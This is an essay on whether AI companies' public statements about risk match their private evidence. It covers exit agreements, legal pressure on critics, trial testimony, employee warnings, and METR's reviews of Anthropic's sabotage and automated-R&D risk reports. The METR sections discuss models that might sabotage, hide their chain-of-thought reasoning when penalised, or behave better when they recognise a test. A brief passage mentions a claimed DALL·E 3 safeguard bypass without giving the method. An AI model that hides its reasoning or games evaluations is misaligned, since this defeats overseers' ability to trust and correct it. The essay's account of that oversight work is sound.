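Former employees can speak more freely than current ones because the company can no longer fire them. But until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, as quoted by Futurism. The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars.

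OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested equity, but a threat can work even if nobody carries it out. A former employee with $2 million in shares who thought there was a 5 percent chance of losing them would expect to lose $100,000 on average by speaking. She might also be unable to explain her silence, so outsiders could mistake it for satisfaction.

OpenAI dropped the terms within days of Vox publishing the story. CNBC saw a memo telling former employees that the company wouldn't cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner. OpenAI released most former employees from the terms, but not those with mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes that confidentiality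 agreements are standard at technology companies, but that tying a ban on criticism to shares had upset some staff.

Nobody disputes that these terms existed, but people dispute what Altman knew about them. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Vox then obtained documents containing the terms, signed by Altman and other executives. His signature shows that he had the chance to learn about the terms, but it doesn't prove that he read them, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare.

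Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of and involvement in the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov's testimony deserves some weight because he worked at OpenAI, but he had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, and no court had tested his claim.

Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged people from reporting concerns to regulators (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Senator Chuck Grassley obtained a copy of the whistleblowers' letter, and in August 2024 he wrote to Altman that he was worried the agreements were stifling such reports (Grassley,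 2024). A company can lawfully ask employees to protect trade secrets, but SEC rules forbid using a contract to stop them from reporting possible securities violations.

### An order to delete a public letter

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, described his dispute with the company in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to its board. In December 2023 he found what he believed was a way around some of the safeguards on DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its products. He told his managers, who sent him to the company's system for reporting security problems. The staff there closed the case the same day because the problem didn't affect Microsoft's network or accounts, and suggested that he contact OpenAI.

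Jones did so on December 9 and heard nothing. Five days later he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3, and told his managers about it. According to Jones, his manager said that Microsoft's legal department wanted him to delete the letter at once and would email him an explanation. He deleted it, but says the explanation never came.

Microsoft replied that it had investigated and found that Jones's techniques did not bypass the filters in any of its image products. It said it had recommended that he use its internal channels so it could test his concerns before he raised them publicly. OpenAI also said the technique did not get past its safety systems. In the statements GeekWire published, neither company denied that lawyers had told Jones to delete the letter.

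Jones's letter didn't explain how to carry out the attack, so Microsoft didn't need to remove it to keep attackers from copying his method. Even if Microsoft was right about the vulnerability, it may have been wrong to keep him from telling OpenAI's board what he thought.

Jones's later complaints didn't depend on the vulnerability. He reported that when he typed only "car accident" into Copilot Designer, a Microsoft product built on DALL·E 3, it produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that the model sometimes sexualized women without being asked to. Microsoft still advertised Copilot as suitable for anyone, and its Android app was rated for everyone. Jones asked for a warning and a rating of 17 and over. The companies hadn't kept the fault secret, but parents were unlikely to learn about it from an OpenAI technical report.

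In February 2024 Jones posted a long criticism of the product on an internal Microsoft forum, where it received over 70,000 views. The company evidently tolerated a good deal of dissent among its staff, but its lawyers had intervened when he addressed the public.

### Subpoenas to critics

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and companies can send one to people they aren't suing. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of its legal battle with Musk, a cofounder who was suing over its plan to become a for-profit company.

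A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a nonprofit that had helped draft California's new AI safety law, SB 53. Calvin claims the company wanted his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says OpenAI also asked his group for its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former employees. Both men said Musk didn't fund them and accused OpenAI of intimidation.

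OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, so OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were backing Encode. He said that using a sheriff's deputy was normal. A news report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15* says Encode did file a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Encode's funding and contacts with Musk, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI would need every message about a state safety law to find out who funded a nonprofit.

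Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas, saying that doing so was possibly "a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but warned against making OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". His criticism is good evidence that OpenAI didn't silence all dissent, and it is also evidence that someone inside the company found the nonprofits' complaint plausible.

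OpenAI's demands could discourage people from talking, whatever the company intended. A small nonprofit may have to hire a lawyer to respond, and an engineer who wants to warn the nonprofit about a danger must now consider whether her former employer will read her messages.

### When a public warning becomes evidence of conspiracy

A lawsuit filed in California on September 18, 2026 gave lawyers another reason to recommend silence. Four AI chatbot subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they say would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent other paying subscribers across the country.

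The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei published his call to slow frontier AI development on September 12, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs say the coordination began earlier, and cite the July statement in which senior staff from several companies asked governments to help pace automated AI development. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

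Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. According to Lawfare, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause by AI labs is a hard case because it would limit what customers can buy in order to make the product safer. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

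The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. Executives can praise the same idea on the same day without promising each other anything, and asking the government for a rule is generally lawful. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which could mean working with rivals or only improving its own safety measures.

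Amodei had been more cautious. He wrote that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and the plaintiffs now use that remark against him. A lawyer could conclude from this, as from the engineer's memo, that acknowledging a problem gives an opponent evidence that the speaker knew about it.

The companies are unlikely to get an antitrust exemption easily. In October the Trump administration dismissed their request for one as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

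A careful lawyer might now tell executives to discuss only their own company's models, address proposals to the government, and avoid endorsing a rival's plan to slow down. An executive who is very worried about losing control of AI might therefore say less about it in public, even if the lawsuit fails. A company that never wanted to cooperate could also use antitrust law as an excuse.

### Laws against false statements and retaliation

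California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives frontier developers a legal reason to be honest about the largest dangers by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

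The law excuses a false statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that stated an unreasonably low estimate of a danger could therefore break the law even if it had convinced itself the estimate was right. Such a violation would be much harder to prove than a misreported test.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and it forbids them from misleading people about whether they follow that plan. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every eight minutes. Damage to its reputation could cost it far more, and so could a lawsuit by investors if it had misled them too.

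The law's whistleblower protections cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A company can't use a contract to stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and it can't punish them for doing so. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they don't have to show that the company has broken any other law. The largest developers must also let them report anonymously and tell them each month what the company is doing about the report.

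These protections would have helped few of the people in the cases above. SB 53 would have prohibited OpenAI from using its exit agreement to stop a safety researcher reporting a catastrophic danger to the state, but it wouldn't have given her the right to criticise the company in a newspaper. Jones's complaint about sexualized images and Cunningham's about research on jobs both fell well outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

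Federal whistleblower laws leave a different gap. The SEC's rules protect people who report possible securities violations, but a company could build a dangerous model without misleading any investor. In May 2025 Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report serious dangers from AI even when those dangers break no law. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to waive that protection. Whistleblower advocates have campaigned for the bill, including through a petition on the site that published Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024).

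## What employees and court records reveal about private views

Despite these pressures, many people who have worked at AI companies have said what they think, some because a court required it. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and employees who speak under their own names risk their careers. Anonymous sources risk less, but readers can't check who they are or what they saw.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

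Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. More than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

The jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had been truthful. The nine jurors took about two hours. Their finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk said he would appeal.

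Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific testimony about safety. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No", according to AIChief.

Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". She had wanted him to stay as chief executive when the board dismissed him in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She complained that he told different people different things, which is serious when the subject is a safety review. But she did not accuse him of hiding a known danger from the public. She now runs her own AI company.

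Former directors also questioned Altman's honesty. Helen Toner said the board dismissed him over "a pattern of behavior" involving his candor and resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Tasha McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a 2023 memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying".

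These accounts aren't fully independent, because Toner said the decision began with concerns Sutskever had confided. Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He said he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman rejected descriptions of him as dishonest.

If Murati is right, her testimony also complicates any comparison between private and public statements. If a chief executive wrongly told a colleague that a model needed no review, and she repeated this in her emails, the company's internal records would match a reassuring public statement even though both were wrong. DuPont's internal reports on its workers' livers were misleading in much the same way.

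Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products. It had also broken up her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Campbell thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. Her testimony doesn't reveal what the company's leaders believed about the danger of AI. They could have closed the teams because they thought the danger was small, or despite privately thinking it was large.

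Some testimony sounded more damaging than it was. Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer said no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he was judging a hypothetical, his answer isn't evidence that Altman did either of these things.

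The trial revealed little about how dangerous OpenAI's leaders privately thought AI was. Gonzalez Rogers did not want a debate over AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). She stopped the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, from using the word "extinction" in front of the jury because she thought it prejudicial.

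### Greg Brockman's journal

Brockman's private journal is the closest thing in the case to the internal documents that exposed the tobacco companies. In 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing about whether a nonprofit could raise enough money to build AGI, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He later said he had meant that a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Local News Matters reported his testimony that his stake in OpenAI was now worth close to $30 billion and that he had paid nothing for it.

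In another entry, from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and his colleagues "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they were turning OpenAI into a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers argued that Brockman and Altman had been giving Musk assurances they didn't mean. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal when she sent the case to trial, writing that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", according to The Next Web.

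OpenAI answered by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Musk had wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for some time. On OpenAI's account, the entry shows Brockman explaining to himself why he couldn't honestly agree to this, and he never did agree.

That reading of the sentence about a lie is plausible, but other evidence fits it less well. Brockman also predicted that if OpenAI became a for-profit company without Musk, Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, had emailed him that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI says that Brockman's preference for a for-profit company was no secret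 and that Musk and his staff knew about it.

The journal is good evidence that Brockman had a financial motive, but the alleged deception was about OpenAI's legal structure rather than the danger of AI. OpenAI's extracts contain one private remark about danger. In notes from a September 2017 call, Sutskever suggested that the company's mission could be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", where "ex risk" presumably means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. Altman had written publicly about the same threat in 2015. OpenAI published the notes to make a point about Musk and corporate structure, so it probably didn't choose them to show that its founders sincerely feared AI.

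### Open letters and resignations

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had important information about the risks of their systems and the quality of their safeguards that the companies weren't obliged to share. They asked for an anonymous way to report concerns, and for protection if they went public after other methods had failed. They didn't identify a particular fact that a company had hidden.

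In July 2026, executives and their staff signed the same letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which appealed for government help in pacing AI development but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore weak evidence of what employees would say if their employers had no part in the text.

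An early copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories. Almost a quarter of them (267) were anonymous, which is odd given that several of their bosses had signed. Some may have feared for their jobs, but others may have wanted to avoid attention.

Several researchers have resigned, Tom Cunningham from OpenAI in 2025 over research on jobs and others over AI safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in February 2026. He wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'*. The remark is troubling from someone in his position, but it is too vague to compare with anything Anthropic has published.

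Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention, and his post on X had over 115 million views within days. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He said neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

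*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. This time, however, two senior researchers still working at Anthropic supported much of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 percent within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon mentioned. Hubinger added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

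Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, Anthropic is very different from a tobacco company whose executives dismissed its scientists' findings.

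Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of hiding anything either. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. A disillusioned employee who had seen a cover-up would probably have mentioned it, but Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and may not have seen much.

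*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. But Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Pachocki had published a post that week calling a race towards self-improving AI risky and supporting binding rules to slow it. Two days later, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. So Coxon and Pachocki largely agreed about the danger, but Coxon thought it was a reason to stop doing the work.

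### Anonymous fears about unreleased models

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies, who said researchers hadn't found a technical way to control the most advanced models. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

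An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The Anthropic spokesperson also pointed to a delay in training a recent model. In the replies Mills published, neither company denied that employees had these fears.

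The companies' leaders gave similar warnings in public that month. Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence six days after the article appeared, and Amodei published his second essay on slowing AI development the same day. Mills also quotes Altman praising Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits. The two companies were therefore not hiding a general fear of losing control. Brockman spoke publicly even though a limit that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost him about $3 billion. But he may not have expected such a limit, since he and Altman didn't say where it should be set.

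The public and private accounts differed more about particular models. In their essays, the leaders wrote that future AI might escape control, but not that many employees already considered existing models unsafe to release. The public wording was also gentler. Anthropic's spokesperson said "the hardest safety work is still ahead", whereas Hubinger had said that there was no plan for superintelligence. Both statements can be true, but Hubinger's would worry most readers more.

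The companies may have been selectively silent about specific findings, or they may still have been deciding what the findings meant. To tell which, an investigator would need dated test results and records of what managers did with them. Mills's sources described opinions and debates, and a company doesn't necessarily mislead anyone by keeping a debate private until it has decided whether to release a model.

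There is clearer evidence of disagreement inside the companies. Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were, which seems to conflict with Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority. Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers rather than executives, or only of Anthropic. Employees may also assume that executives who keep training stronger models can't really be worried. But an executive could be very worried and still keep training them, believing that a less careful rival would otherwise win.

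### Who speaks and who stays

The people who resign or talk to reporters are not a random sample of a company's staff. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI together had 10,000 employees. If 500 of them thought the newest models were unsafe and 5 percent of those talked to a reporter, she would have 25 sources. She would also have 25 if 5,000 thought so and 0.5 percent of them talked. Her article could say "many employees" in either case, and readers couldn't tell from the number of sources whether that meant 5 percent of the staff or 50 percent.

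The July letter has a similar problem. Anthropic employees made up 533 of the 1,134 names on the early list, but that doesn't show what share of the company's staff agreed with the letter. Some who didn't sign may have thought the danger was exaggerated, and others may have thought the letter was too weak. A confidential survey of every employee would be much more informative.

Money affects former employees as well as current ones. Coxon resigned two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and he told Axios he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's value. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Todor Markov, one of 12 former OpenAI employees who supported Musk's case in 2025, told Fortune that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot if Musk won.

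Employees who stay may have unvested shares to protect, so their silence doesn't mean they are satisfied. OpenAI's old exit agreements also kept some people quiet after they left. But it's unclear which way share ownership biases those who do speak, since frightening claims could raise or lower a company's value.

Beliefs affect who joins a company too. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading companies, so it probably attracts people who were already worried about AI. The concern among its senior staff could therefore come from views they held before joining rather than from anything they have seen in private. A company could test this by asking employees for their estimates of the risk before and after they first work with an unreleased model. If the estimates rose sharply, the employees would probably have learned something the public didn't know.

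## Public risk reports and incident notices compared with private evidence

An outsider who reads a company's private documents can compare them line by line with its public ones. Anthropic has allowed this since 2025. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reads the unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report, questions the company about it, and publishes an opinion. METR has mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions, but it has also found thin evidence, an inaccurate summary, and a public statement more reassuring than the private text behind it.

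### How METR checks a risk report

The first of these reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a catastrophe. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of its report, with the proposed redactions and replacement text. The team soon received a critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team as well, and could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel.

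Anthropic (2025) said it removed passages from the public report because they could help people misuse AI or were too commercially sensitive to publish. METR asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were true, whether the benefits of secrecy outweighed the harm to the public, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and reasonable. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR thought the information on model differences was important to its own judgment, so it asked Anthropic for a summary of the missing text, which Anthropic provided.

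METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalizes suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behavior. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. If METR had not asked for details, the company's public and private accounts would have matched, but both might have been wrong.

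METR had limited means of catching a false answer. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's responses to the list, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. A company determined to deceive METR could probably have done so, because most of the evidence came from the company.

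Anthropic and METR had a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked METR's review before publication. It made no changes. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic had been too confident that a model couldn't recognise a test and behave better during it.

### Sound conclusions with weak evidence

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had redacted and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It thought publishing any of the five in full would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little about the risk, though Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

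METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main objections to the argument were that Anthropic hadn't studied closely enough whether the model behaved well only because it knew it was in a test, and that Anthropic relied mostly on a small survey of its own employees to show that the model lacked dangerous abilities. METR said it would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

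In one case, the public report made the model look more dangerous than Anthropic's private evidence did. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

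In May, METR returned to the staff survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). That section of Anthropic's February report covered whether a model could automate research and development, which might make AI improve faster than people could manage. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 percent, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 1 percent or 49 percent.

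Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify, then reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the summary "not accurate". It suggested saying instead that 15 people had put the chance below 50 percent, some after a follow-up, and that one hadn't directly answered.

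The missing answer was a small error, and Anthropic had already disclosed the five initial responses in another public document. Its follow-up is more revealing because it questioned only the people who gave worrying answers, so it could discover that someone had overestimated the model but not that someone had underestimated it. A sincere but self-serving belief would produce this uneven standard of evidence. The survey's wording also favored reassuring answers, since it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

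METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and did neither.

METR published two versions of its review, one covering the report as Anthropic first released it and another allowing for the corrections Anthropic planned to make. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first. This is sensible, because otherwise a company that corrects its report after a reviewer complains will seem to have been right from the start.

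### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

In its next risk report, published on August 14, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment here means that a model pursues something its developers didn't intend.

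Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that it failed to notice for eleven months. It revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Comparing public and private documents would not have exposed the gap before Anthropic found it.

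Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised that Anthropic had disclosed so many of its mistakes, provided it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". METR, which could check part of this, reviewed two sections of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did a relatively light review in October, based only on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but didn't change their conclusions.

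### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The other section covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report said AI had made this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The figure mattered because a doubling in the rate of progress is a warning sign under Anthropic's safety policy.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in that version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

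At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes about 23.6 months of progress in a year, about 11 days short of the 24 months it would make at exactly double the old pace. The public sentence was true of the central estimate, so it would be hard to call false even under SB 53. But a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean that the speedup was 1.3 or 1.5, well short of the threshold.

It also left out how unsure Anthropic was. If, for example, the company thought there was a 60 percent chance that the true figure was below 1.97, it would have put the chance of a figure of 2 or more at just under 40 percent. Anyone deciding how closely to supervise Anthropic would have wanted to know that.

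This is a clear but mild case of a company playing down a risk in public. Anthropic described its position relative to the threshold as more certain than its own evidence suggested. But it also gave METR the document that showed this and let METR publish the discrepancy, which no tobacco company did for an outside reviewer. The two versions don't show whether the omission came from careless editing, a wish to keep the figures from competitors, or a wish to avoid admitting that the threshold was so close.

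The safety consequences were probably small at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These views are consistent because an early warning is meant to come while the danger is still low.

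### Why a much larger private number would not prove a lie

METR published a longer study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

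Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was a score that combines results from many tests. The score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

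In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Those polls alone wouldn't show that "not yet by a factor of 2" was a lie, because a company can speed up its researchers much more than it speeds up progress on its models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both figures could be right. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen its redacted evidence. In her simple model, progress comes from computing power used in training and from better methods, and each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units a year to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so researchers have to improve their methods three times as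 fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experimental computing matter equally, the pace at which methods improve rises with the square root of labor, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimates that it takes roughly four to nine times as much. She then raises her estimate because easy ideas run out, and arrives at a very uncertain figure of about ten. This is surprisingly close to what the staff said, although METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

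Some of the best evidence of acceleration came from models the public had never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Newer internal models made a lasting change look more likely. Outsiders could therefore have studied every public model carefully and still reached a more reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's staff.

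### What the redactions left out

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't check some of the most important steps in METR's reasoning, including why it thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress.

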